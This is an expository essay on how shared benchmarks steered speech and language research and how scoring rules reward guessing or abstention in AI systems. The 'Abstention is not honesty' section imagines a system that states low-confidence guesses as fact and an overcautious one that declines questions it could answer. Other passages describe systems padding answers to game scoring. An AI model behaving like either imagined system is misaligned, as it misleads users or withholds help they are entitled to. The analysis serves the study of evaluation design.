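# How shared evaluations have redirected research fields, and what this implies for rewarding AI systems that admit uncertainty

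## What a shared evaluation is and how its scoring rule rewards guessing or silence

A shared evaluation is a test in which many research groups run their systems on the same task and data, and an organiser compares the results using the same score. Artificial intelligence researchers usually call a standing test of this kind a benchmark. Researchers in speech recognition, machine translation and protein structure prediction have organised much of their work around such tests, and the developers of language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) now compete on many at once.

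Research groups tend to build what scores well, so a detail of the scoring rule, such as the score for replying "I don't know", can affect what a whole field produces. That score has been disputed since *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argued that the main AI benchmarks reward guessing and should change their scoring.

### The parts of a shared evaluation

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what benchmark scores can support, lists four components of a benchmark: a problem that specifies what the system must predict, a standard dataset split into a training part and an evaluation part, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Organisers often withhold the answers to the evaluation part so that nobody can build a system around them. The task and the score are usually chosen by an organiser who is also the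 funder or works for one. The *headline metric* is the one score by which people rank and report systems. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a dataset and a metric become a benchmark when a community of researchers adopts them as its shared framework for comparing methods.

MNIST, a test from 1998, is a simple example of a shared evaluation. The task is to name the handwritten digit, from 0 to 9, in a small grey image. The score is accuracy, the share of images that the system labels correctly, and a public leaderboard still tracks the results. Current methods reach about 99.87%, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note, so the field regards the test as solved. Accuracy gives a system no reason to flag a digit as illegible, because a blank counts as a miss, while a blind guess is right about one time in ten.

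The common task method organises research around shared data, a published automatic score and a withheld test set. Its appeal is that constant test conditions let researchers attribute differences in scores to the systems themselves. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) identifies two weaknesses: openly published test questions can leak into training data, and repeated testing on one benchmark encourages developers to fit the test at the expense of the broader task.

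### How a score redirects a field

Shared evaluations redirect research most directly through funding. After the AI boom of the late 1970s had collapsed, Charles Wayne restarted American research funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019) argue in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other kind of programme could have won funding in the United States at the time. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has organised most of its speech and language research around common tasks since 1987, according to the abstract of a talk at the 2011 annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The agency began doing this to guard against fraud, but the speaker thought the most important effects might be lower barriers to entry and faster communication among scientists.

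Publication has a more diffuse effect. Machine learning researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best previous result on a relevant benchmark. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, complain that chasing record scores displaces more promising work, including collaboration across disciplines.

Evaluations influence a laboratory's daily work. A developer changes the training data or the architecture, reruns the test, and keeps the change if the score rises. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, including when they select data, architectures and algorithms. A scoring rule can therefore shape a system even if nobody trained it directly on the score.

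Over longer periods, the score influences which methods survive. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, judge that the recent emphasis on shared benchmarks was good for deep nets, the many-layered neural networks behind current AI. Colleagues had privately suggested to them that the field was slow to see the merit of these networks because it had no way to check whether the idea was any good. This account relies on recollection rather than measurement, and hardware also got faster over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much credit benchmarks deserve.

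Shared evaluations have done much of this steering through a single metric. Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020), in *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, examined 2,298 benchmark datasets in a public repository of results, using data up to mid-2020. For 77.2% of the datasets, researchers had reported only one metric. Accuracy was the most common, reported for 38% of the datasets, and it was usually the only metric reported for them.

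### When answering pays

Suppose that a system may either answer a question or abstain, meaning that it declines with a reply such as "I don't know". A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, the error penalty. If the system's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining yields 0 for certain, so answering pays when p − L(1 − p) > 0. Gathering the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and hence

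p > L/(1 + L) = t.

For each of four penalties, the table gives the correctness threshold t and the expected score from answering at different levels of p.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

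A negative entry marks a question on which the system does better to stay silent. (Readers who consult the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues will find a penalty of 2 beside the threshold of 0.75. That is a slip, since their own formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3.)

Plain accuracy is the row with L = 0. Every entry there is positive because a guess earns p on average, so abstaining ties with guessing only when the guess has no chance of being right. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a system can answer 60 correctly but can only guess on the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it picks options at random, its expected score is 70, and the extra ten points come from luck. With L = 1, the same guesses produce about ten hits and thirty misses, and the expected score drops to 40.

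Penalties can also be too large. A system that never answers scores 0 under this rule, which is called the always-abstain baseline. A system that answers every question beats that baseline only if its accuracy exceeds t. With L = 3, a system that gets 70 questions right and 30 wrong scores 70 − 90 = −20, which is below the baseline. On a hard test with a large penalty, a useless system that never answers may rank first.

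Other scoring rules create the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that an error penalty of L is strategically equivalent to giving t points for an abstention and none for an error, so L = 3 corresponds to 75% credit for "I don't know". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rule that gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and zero for an abstention, so the expected score from answering is p − t. At a given t, all these versions rank systems identically but produce different leaderboard scores. At t = 0.75, a system that never answers would score 75% under the partial-credit version and zero under the others.

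Chow derived the underlying rule for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on how a recognition system that may reject doubtful inputs should trade errors against rejections. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) give it in modern notation in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. An error carries a penalty of 1, a rejection a penalty of c, and a correct label no penalty. The best policy is to reject whenever the most probable label has a probability of 1 − c or less. In points, a wrong answer leaves a system 1 + L points worse off than a right one, and an abstention leaves it 1 point worse off, so the relative penalty for rejecting is c = 1/(1 + L), and 1 − c is L/(1 + L), the same t as before. Plain accuracy corresponds to c = 1, where an abstention loses as much as a wrong answer.

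Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are known, but a system does not need their exact values. If c is 0.2, it only needs to know whether the best label's probability exceeds 0.8. Even that can be hard to determine, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that such probabilities are especially difficult to estimate with deep neural networks. A penalty gives developers a reason to have a system abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but the system still needs a way to identify those cases.

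### Coverage, calibration and proper scoring rules

When systems may abstain, describing their performance takes both their accuracy on the questions they answer and their *coverage*, the share of questions they answer. Suppose a cautious system answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 45 right, for 50% coverage and 90% accuracy. A rival answers all 100 and gets 60 right, for 100% coverage and 60% accuracy. Plain accuracy over all 100 questions puts the rival ahead, 60 to 45. With a penalty of L = 1 for each wrong answer, the cautious system leads 40 to 20, and it stays ahead as long as L is above about 0.43.

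Accuracy on answered questions is a poor headline metric by itself, since a system can reach 100% by answering only the one question it is sure of. Researchers who study the problem therefore consider coverage together with risk (the average error on the cases a system accepts), as *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) does. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out three designs an organiser can use. The cost-based model penalises errors, as L does. The bounded-improvement model requires a minimum accuracy on the accepted cases and rewards coverage, while the bounded-coverage model fixes the coverage and rewards low error.

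*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system attaches "80% sure" to 50 answers and 40 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 30 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A system can be perfectly calibrated and still not help its user tell right answers from wrong ones. This happens, for example, when it is right on 60% of a test and attaches "60% sure" to every answer.

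A *proper scoring rule* is a score for stated probabilities whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. The usual example is the Brier score, which takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the difference, so lower is better. A forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% raises the expected score to 0.25, and reporting certainty raises it to 0.30. If the rule used the absolute difference without squaring it, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting certainty, so forecasters would learn to exaggerate.

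Blagec and colleagues repeat a long-standing criticism that accuracy is not a proper scoring rule. They add that the Brier score splits into one term for calibration and one for discrimination, the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. The "60% sure" system lacks discrimination. The penalty rule with L falls between accuracy and the Brier score, since it reveals only whether a system's confidence is above or below t.

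### Abstention is not honesty

A system can score well under a penalty for wrong answers without being honest. Honesty means asserting only what one believes, with the confidence one has, so it differs from both accuracy and frequent abstention. Three imagined systems, all given the same 100 questions, show how large these differences can be.

An overcautious system could answer 80 of the questions correctly, but it answers only the 30 on which it is almost certain. It gets all 30 right and returns "I don't know" for the rest. That response is inaccurate for the 50 other questions it could have answered correctly, even though it looks modest.

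A pliable system is well calibrated, so when a user asks for percentages, the ones it gives match how often it is right. But when the user insists on a plain answer, it states its most likely answer as fact, even if it has put the chance of being right at 20%. If the user insists on plain answers to all 100 questions, the system gets 55 right and states 45 wrong answers as fact.

An ignorant but honest system knows ten answers. It gives those ten and admits that it does not know the other 90.

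Plain accuracy ranks the pliable system first with 55, ahead of the reticent one with 30 and the honest one with 10. At L = 1, the reticent system leads with 30, while the pliable system's 45 falsehoods bring it down to 10, level with the honest one. At L = 3, the pliable system falls to −80. No value of L puts the honest system first, and perhaps none should, since users also want answers. But raising the penalty discourages wrong assertions, which is a narrower aim than encouraging honesty.

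Real systems show a similar gap between how confident they are and how readily they answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports 1,000 trials in which Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, could abstain but was given no confidence threshold. It tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below 38.6%, a cutoff that would be too low under a penalty of 1. When the researchers stated a threshold, the model abstained more as the threshold rose, but it gave its own confidence too little weight, with one extra point of confidence offsetting only about 0.66 of a point of threshold. How readily a model answers is therefore partly separate from what it knows, and an instruction can change the first without changing the second.

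This is why the arithmetic is not enough to predict what a new scoring rule would do. It gives the best policy for a system that knows its own chances of being right. It does not show whether laboratories would improve that self-knowledge or only adjust how often their systems decline to answer, or whether a field would adopt the new score at all. These questions are about how researchers and their systems behave when a field's main score starts to reward admitting uncertainty, and several fields have changed their scores in ways that bear on them.

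## Speech recognition and information extraction, 1966 to 1998

Speech and language research had few shared evaluations before the mid-1980s. Groups demonstrated their systems on small examples that they had often chosen themselves, and funders had to judge from those. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. The senior researchers remembered "toy" demonstrations and DARPA grants that required no deliverables. One called the grants "patient money" and recalled that a system impressed people by doing something no machine had done before.

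### Pierce's criticisms of translation and speech research

John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, attacked this way of working in two fields. In 1964 he became chairman of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the National Academy of Sciences formed to advise the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA on machine translation. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. In a test the committee cited, people who read raw machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee also saw little need for the technology, because the supply of human translators exceeded the demand.

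ALPAC reprinted sentences from a 1954 demonstration and noted that they were more readable than the output of four systems from 1964 and later. The 1954 program had to translate only simple, selected sentences, and the committee called such results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the comparison unfair because the later systems had to translate unprepared scientific text and two of them were still prototypes. But the episode shows why a demonstration on selected text is a poor measure of progress. ALPAC complained that the government had no reliable way to measure translation quality, and it put practical evaluation methods first on its list of research to support.

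Hutchins credits the ALPAC report with ending substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years, but he also shows that its impact is easy to exaggerate. Projects at Harvard, Washington and Michigan had ended before the report appeared, and the Georgetown project, whose system ALPAC criticised by name, had received no funding after 1963. Other projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The committee's often-repeated figure of $20 million in government spending is also too high, because it includes grants for computer equipment and unrelated linguistics. Hutchins puts the real sum nearer $12–13 million.

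In 1969, Pierce criticised speech recognition research in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He argued that people understand speech largely by guessing from context, so a general speech recogniser would need the intelligence and language knowledge of a native speaker. He also thought that researchers learned little from the elaborate systems they built: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." According to Furui's retrospective *Whither Speech Recognition?* (2015), which reuses the letter's title, the criticism stopped speech recognition research at Bell Laboratories for several years.

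The effect on public funding is harder to establish. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, blames Pierce's two criticisms for the lack of funding for American research on speech recognition and machine translation from 1975 to 1986. That explanation fits translation better than speech, because DARPA began a five-year speech programme in 1971, two years after the letter. Pierce's objections may have mattered more after that programme ended, when its sponsors had to decide whether to fund another.

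### Harpy and the targets of 1971

The scientists who proposed the programme, called Speech Understanding Research, set numerical targets for 1976. A system had to accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers, recorded in a quiet room through a good microphone. It could restrict speakers to a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a "highly artificial" grammar and a narrow task. It had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. It also had to run within a few times real time on a machine that executed 100 million instructions per second, which allowed about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. Reddy recalls in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that the field had almost no experience with connected speech when the programme began. The planners gave it only a moderate chance of success.

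Accuracy here meant getting the meaning right. For Hearsay-II, one of two systems that Reddy's group built at Carnegie Mellon University, a response was correct if it produced the same database query as a perfect transcript would have. A system could get a small word wrong without losing credit. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues report in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that late in 1976 Hearsay-II got at least one word wrong in 19% of its test sentences but got the meaning wrong in 9%.

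Harpy, the other Carnegie Mellon system, was the only one that clearly met the targets. Its developers wrote a grammar that defined every sentence a user was allowed to say when making requests to a document database. A program turned the grammar into a network of words, replaced each word with a graph of its possible pronunciations, and adjusted the connections where neighbouring words change each other's sounds. For the vocabulary of 1,011 words, this took 13 hours of computing and produced a network of 15,000 nodes. Each complete path through the network represented the sounds of one permitted sentence.

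Harpy cut the signal into short segments and moved through the network one segment at a time. For each node it could have reached, it kept the score of the best path leading there. It then dropped every path that scored too far below the best path overall, a method called beam search. Harpy therefore kept many paths when the sound was ambiguous and few when one path was clearly ahead. It typically compared only about 3% of the nodes with the sound.

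Hearsay-II used separate programs for syllables, words, grammar and meaning. Each program posted its guesses to a shared store, the "blackboard", and the others built on them. HWIM, which the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman built for a travel-planning task, also combined several kinds of linguistic knowledge. The table gives the final results of these systems and of one from the System Development Corporation (SDC), as Erman and colleagues reproduce them. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows at each point in a sentence.

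| System | Sentences misunderstood | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | under 10% | not set | many | not set | about 300 |
| Harpy | 5% | 184 | 5 | 33 | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% and 26% | 22 | 1 | 33 and 46 | 85 |
| HWIM | 56% | 124 | 3 | 196 | 500 |
| SDC | 76% | 54 | 1 | 105 | 92 |

Hearsay-II has two error rates because its developers tested it with two grammars. The lower rate, for the simpler grammar, would have met the accuracy target, but it comes from a test of 22 sentences, two of which were misunderstood. Reddy gives an error rate of about 16% for the same grammar, from roughly 100 sentences of training data, so it is doubtful that Hearsay-II met the target.

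HWIM's grammar allowed about six times as many words at each point as Harpy's did, which made its task much harder, so the table doesn't show that linguistic knowledge was useless. Error rates also varied with grammar within a single system. When Hearsay-II went from the simple grammar to a more complex one, the share of sentences with any error rose from about 16% to 42%, according to Reddy. Erman and colleagues warn that the field had no agreed way to adjust for such differences. The teams had a common set of targets, but most of them chose their own tasks, speakers and test sentences.

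Harpy and Hearsay-II did share a task and test data, so their results are directly comparable. Erman and colleagues think Harpy won partly because its efficient network let it pursue doubtful paths for longer, and partly because it had better rules for the joins between words. They also mention that Harpy's developers had tuned it far more. Its structure was settled earlier and each test run took little computing time, whereas Hearsay-II and HWIM both went through massive changes late in the programme.

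Harpy could search so efficiently because it was built on the assumption that users would stay within its grammar. Every complete path was a permitted sentence, so if a user said something else, the best match was still a permitted sentence, but not the one spoken. Hearsay-II's designers wanted it to respond sensibly even to speech outside the grammar, but the 1971 targets did not reward that.

### Charles Wayne and measured competition

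Reddy considered the programme's goals a rare five-year prediction in AI that came true on time and within budget, but the funding ended anyway. When DARPA returned to the field in the mid-1980s, its programme manager Charles Wayne had to convince sponsors who remembered Pierce's criticism. He proposed that every funded group take part in a shared evaluation, scored by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a neutral government agency. Sponsors could then see whether the systems were improving.

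Many engineers who agreed with Pierce thought measurement could not make a hopeless problem solvable. Speech researchers disliked the plan too. In Liberman's summary, they felt they were back in first grade, being told exactly what to do and then tested over and over. He reports that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. Some groups joined without funding because they wanted to exchange methods. Harpy's developers had already benefited from easy, frequent testing, and Wayne's plan let any group with the data work the same way.

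The new speech evaluations began in 1986 and for several years used a single collection of recordings, called Resource Management. In *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation*, Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues credit the competition these evaluations created with quickly spreading new techniques through speech laboratories worldwide. They were insiders who designed the next round of tests, and many of them worked for participating laboratories. They also criticise the Resource Management tests for not supporting any of the work researchers wanted to do on unfamiliar accents, microphones and subject matter.

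The organisers tried to correct that in November 1993. Every group had to take a central test, the Hub, in which systems transcribed people reading aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. In one required version, all systems had to use the same training recordings, about 62 hours of speech, and the same statistics of word sequences, so that differences in score would reflect how well each system modelled sound. Nine optional tests, the Spokes, covered problems such as background noise, non-native speakers and unknown microphones.

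Eleven groups took part. None entered the Spoke designed to test whether systems could cope with a different newspaper, the *San Jose Mercury*, without any training on it. Kubala and colleagues do not explain why. One test in one year is weak evidence, but it suggests that offering a measure for a neglected problem is not enough to make researchers work on it.

### Word error rate

The headline metric in these speech tests was word error rate. A scoring program aligns the system's transcript with a correct one and counts the substitutions (S), where the system wrote a different word, the deletions (D), where it left a word out, and the insertions (I), where it added a word that nobody said. It then divides the total by N, the number of words in the correct transcript:

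word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a speaker says "do not send the report to the new office" and the system writes "do now send a report to new office today". It has substituted "now" for "not" and "a" for "the", dropped the second "the", and added "today". The word error rate is these four errors divided by the nine words spoken, or 44%.

Each error counts the same, although changing "not" to "now" reverses the instruction and the other three errors are minor by comparison. A system that got every word right except "not" would have an error rate of 11%, and its user would send the report. Word error rate also does not account for confidence. The system submits a single transcript and gains nothing by marking "now" as doubtful.

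The metric also encourages guessing. When a system detects a word but cannot identify it, leaving a gap counts as one deletion, a wrong guess counts as one substitution, and a right guess counts as no error. Guessing can therefore only help, as under plain accuracy, unless the sound may not have been a word, in which case a guess risks an insertion. A system that returns nothing has a word error rate of 100%, and a system that inserts enough words can exceed 100%.

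The switch from semantic error to word error changed what researchers were trying to build. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), a Bell Laboratories paper, distinguishes transcription, which turns speech into text without regard for meaning, from understanding, which turns speech into the right action. It calls the uses of transcription rather artificial and argues that transcription may be impossible without some understanding. Pierce had made much the same argument twenty years earlier.

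The laboratories used word statistics as a simpler substitute for understanding. The language model that Kubala and colleagues specified for the 1993 Hub predicted each word from the two before it, using counts from about 35 million words of newspaper text. Such a model does not represent what a sentence means, but it gives likely word sequences higher scores, which is what a transcription test requires. DARPA still tested understanding in its air travel evaluations of the early 1990s, which penalized a wrong answer more heavily than no answer.

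### The Message Understanding Conferences

DARPA also supported shared evaluations of written language. The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), which a US Navy laboratory started in 1987, tested information extraction, the task of finding specified facts in a text and entering them in a database. The organisers gave each group a *template*, a form with slots. In 1991 and 1992 the texts were news reports about terrorism in Latin America, and the slots included the type of attack, date, place, perpetrator and target. A system had to decide which articles described a relevant attack and fill in a template for each one.

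Scorers compared the result with templates that people had filled in by hand. *Precision* is the share of the system's entries that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the entries in the answer key that the system found. Suppose the key has 100 entries, and a system makes 80, of which 44 are right. Its precision is 44/80, or 55%, and its recall is 44/100, or 44%. The *F-measure* combines the two. In its balanced form it is

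F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to about 49% here. The actual MUC rules also gave half credit for partly correct entries.

Unlike word error rate, the F-measure penalizes a wrong entry slightly more than a blank, because both lower recall but only the wrong entry lowers precision. With C correct entries, A total entries and K entries in the key, the formula simplifies to F = 2C/(A + K). Adding an entry with probability p of being correct makes the expected score 2(C + p)/(A + K + 1), which is higher than F whenever p is greater than F/2. The system above gains from any entry with more than about a 24% chance of being correct, which corresponds to a penalty of roughly a third of a point per error. The threshold is lower for weaker systems, so the weakest have the most to gain from guessing. A system that leaves every slot blank scores zero, the same as one that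 gets every entry wrong.

The tests soon affected how groups built their systems. SRI International, a research institute in California, entered the 1991 conference with TACITUS, which tried to work out the full grammatical structure of each sentence and then reason about its meaning. It took about 36 hours to process 100 messages. For 1992, Jerry Hobbs, Douglas Appelt and their colleagues at SRI built FASTUS, which used finite-state patterns. These are permitted sequences that a simple program can check from left to right, such as a perpetrator, a verb of attacking and a target. FASTUS looked for trigger words, grouped the nearby words into short phrases and matched the phrases against its patterns, ignoring the rest of the sentence. It then merged the matches that seemed to describe the same attack.

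FASTUS processed 100 messages in about 12 minutes. In 1992 it reached 44% recall and 55% precision, the figures in the example above, which put it among the better systems. Its developers had been encouraged by a University of Massachusetts group that had done well in 1991 without deep analysis. Other groups followed, including Ralph Grishman's at New York University, which had relied on full grammatical parsing but switched to pattern matching for the 1995 conference. The group described the change in a paper subtitled "Where's the Syntax?"

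This was a reasonable response to the task, because most of a news report is irrelevant to a form about attacks, and deep analysis takes time and introduces errors on sentences that contribute nothing to the score. Quick processing also let developers run the whole test collection repeatedly and correct the patterns that failed, as Harpy's developers had done. But patterns for terrorist attacks were of little use for company mergers, and sponsors worried that each evaluation was producing systems for a single topic.

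### The redesign of 1995

The organisers of the sixth conference, in 1995, set out to change this. According to a brief history by Grishman and Beth Sundheim in 1996, the organisers wanted components useful in any domain, systems developers could adapt quickly to a new topic, and more work on deeper understanding. To encourage quick adaptation, they announced the topic of the main template task, changes of company management, only about a month before the test.

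To assess deeper understanding, the organisers planned to test three abilities directly. *Coreference* means recognising that "the company", "it" and "IBM" refer to the same thing. *Word sense disambiguation* means deciding which meaning of a word such as "bank" the writer intended. *Predicate-argument structure* records who did what to whom. The organisers dropped the last two before the evaluation, so coreference was the only one of the three tests that groups could enter.

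Seven of the 16 participating groups entered the coreference test, and 15 entered a simpler one, *named entity recognition*, in which a system marks the names of people, organisations and places along with dates and sums of money. More than half of the named entity systems scored above 90%, close to human performance. The best F-measure on the management template was only about 56%. The conferences ended after a seventh round in 1998, and named entity recognition became a standard task in the field.

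The redesign widened the field's work, though mainly through the shallowest of the new tasks, finding names. The scoring rule was one reason. Finding names was also easy to attempt and immediately useful to customers, while people often disagreed about the right answers for coreference. As with the speech Spokes, the organisers offered a way to measure harder work, but groups still entered the tests that suited their existing systems and budgets.

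### The charge of monoculture

Liberman views these years favourably because he thinks the common tasks helped scientists explore a large space of possible solutions. Kenneth Church, who took part in the revival of statistical methods, agrees that the field is better off but has reservations. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later. Church and his allies had only wanted "a seat at the table", and he fears they succeeded so well that little room remains for other kinds of research.

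Bernard Koch and David Peterson develop that fear into a history of the whole field in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024). They argue that scientists had once made progress by exploring freely and judging one another's theories, but that the government's turn to benchmarks in the late 1980s redefined progress as steady improvement in predictive accuracy on example datasets. They acknowledge that benchmarks helped newcomers contribute quickly and showed everyone which methods worked. But researchers, they say, had little reason to pursue an approach that would score badly for years before it scored well. In their account, this conservatism led to a monoculture, a field committed to one family of methods, which in the 2010s came to be large neural networks.

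Some researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed describe the same thing. One complained that "everybody collapses on this one approach" and abandons the others. Another spoke of linguists who had left the field because they felt alienated by its focus on machine learning. But others praised benchmarks for bringing people together to exchange ideas, and for ending loyalty to elegant methods that performed poorly. The interviewees also blamed the convergence on shared software, which makes the dominant methods the easiest to use, and on reviewers with a stake in current trends. The sample was small, and Gururaja and colleagues found some participants through others' recommendations, so the study is better evidence of which opinions exist than of how common they are.

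Some interviewees blamed the demand for immediate results for the neglect of neural networks until about 2011, while Church and Liberman credit benchmarks with the networks' eventual acceptance. Both could be right, since it is hard to get funding for an idea while it scores badly on a benchmark, but researchers can't easily ignore it once its scores are good.

### How much credit the score deserves

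The statistical methods that came to dominate speech recognition are older than Wayne's evaluations. James Baker demonstrated Dragon at Carnegie Mellon in April 1974. It used a Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states and assigns a probability to each step from one state to the next. Dragon was more accurate than Hearsay-I, the group's first system, but 5 to 10 times slower. According to the abstract of *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Harpy came out of a systematic comparison of these two systems. Its designers kept Dragon's network but removed the transition probabilities, so Harpy met the 1976 targets without part of the approach that later prevailed.

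IBM was meanwhile paying for its own research outside the DARPA programme. Erman and colleagues note that IBM's stated goals allowed little reliance on the restricted grammars and tasks that made the DARPA systems workable. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM developed statistical recognition during the 1970s without a public competition. In the 1980s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon tried both hand-built knowledge and statistical learning. Their statistical system, Sphinx, could recognise large-vocabulary continuous speech from any speaker. Reddy, in *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, dates its demonstration to 1987. The formal evaluations had started only a year earlier, so they can hardly have inspired its methods.

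Computers became much cheaper over the same period. The designers of Hearsay-II expected this to help Harpy's approach, because its networks grew very large as the permitted language became more complex. More data also helped. The 1976 version of Hearsay-II needed 20 to 30 training sentences from its speaker, while the 1993 Hub test allowed training on over 37,000 recorded utterances. The growth in data was partly a result of the evaluations, since sponsors paid for many of these recordings so that laboratories could take the tests. Even Liberman and Wayne credit several causes. A summary of their 2020 article in the magazine of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, lists strong multiyear funding, larger datasets and faster computers alongside the common task method.

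Nobody can rerun the 1980s without the evaluations, so we can only guess how much they sped up progress. The best argument that they helped is that sponsors who had lost faith in the field paid for three more decades of research once they could see error rates fall, and research groups copied each other's successful methods because they could trust the comparisons.

The effect on the direction of research is easier to see, because some changes followed the scoring closely. SRI and New York University replaced deep analysis with pattern matching while competing on template scores, though both had the expertise to continue with the older approach. In speech recognition, sponsors switched from measuring misunderstood sentences to measuring wrong words, and the main test no longer required a system to act on what was said. Neither IBM's mathematics nor faster computers required that choice of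 measure. Under it, a system that could detect its probable errors scored no better for flagging them.

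## The air travel evaluations of 1990 to 1994 and their penalty for wrong answers

Alongside the word-error evaluations, DARPA ran another series of tests in which a system could gain by recognising that it was probably wrong. These tests used the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), a database of flights, fares and airports that people could question in ordinary English. A system could answer a query correctly, answer it wrongly or respond "No Answer", and until 1993 a wrong answer counted twice as much against it as no answer. DARPA then began penalising the two equally. The official results from both periods survive, so ATIS is a rare chance to see what happens when a field stops rewarding abstention, the reverse of what researchers now propose for AI benchmarks.

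### The task and its reference answers

The organisers wanted to score understanding automatically, but researchers had no agreed way of writing down what a sentence means, so the organisers compared answers instead. Boisen and Bates explain in *A Practical Methodology for the Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems* that this method assumes a system understood the query if it retrieved the correct data. Annotators wrote a database command for each test query, and a program compared the data this command retrieved with the data the system returned. Groups could take the test using typed transcripts of the queries, the recorded speech, or both.

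Everyone also had to interpret the queries in the same way. A shared document, the Principles of Interpretation, settled questions such as whether a flight that serves only a snack counts as serving meals, and whether a flight that stops in Chicago counts as direct. By early 1993 it had grown to about ten pages.

At first, an answer was correct if it contained the reference data, even if it also contained other information. A system could therefore get credit without working out which question the user had asked. Suppose it replied to every question about a flight with the flight's number, times, cities and meal service. Boisen and Bates point out that the same row of data would be correct for both "When does American Airlines flight 152 leave?" and "Does the 9:20 flight to Chicago serve meals?"

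At a meeting in February 1991, participants raised the concern that some groups were padding their answers in this way. Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues report in *DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results* that the next official tests therefore used two reference answers for each query. A correct answer had to include everything in the minimal answer and nothing outside the maximal one. For a question about an arrival time, the minimal answer was the flight's identifier and the time. The maximal answer also allowed the airline and flight number, but not the meals or fares.

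A system could still be right by accident. In *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding*, Hirschman, Bates and colleagues give the example of a system that misrecognizes "Tuesday" as "Wednesday". If the flights run daily, its answer matches the reference, but a user who notices the wrong day will reasonably distrust it.

The scoring also left out many queries for which "I don't know" would have been the best reply. Annotators set aside any query without a clear reference answer, for example because it was vague or asked for information that the database did not hold. In November 1992 they set aside 328 of the 1,002 test queries. Systems still received these queries, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest, but the organisers ignored the replies. A system therefore got no credit for recognising that the database could not answer a question, and lost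 nothing by inventing a reply.

### Why a wrong answer counted double

The first ATIS evaluation, in June 1990, had only 90 scored queries. Bates, Boisen and Makhoul, in *Developing an Evaluation Methodology for Spoken Language Systems*, recall that the planners had expected to report a simple percentage of correct answers, but changed their minds when they saw that some systems could not answer every query and that giving a wrong answer was significantly different from giving none. They reported correct answers, wrong answers and unanswered queries separately, and left open how heavily to penalise a wrong answer.

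The organisers later combined the outcomes into a headline metric, the weighted error:

weighted error = (number of No Answers + 2 × number of wrong answers) / number of queries.

Hirschman and colleagues say they believed wrong answers might be worse than no answer, at least in some applications. They had not measured how much worse. In *SRI International Results February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test*, Appelt and Jackson of SRI remark that the organisers chose the metric mainly for its intuitive appeal.

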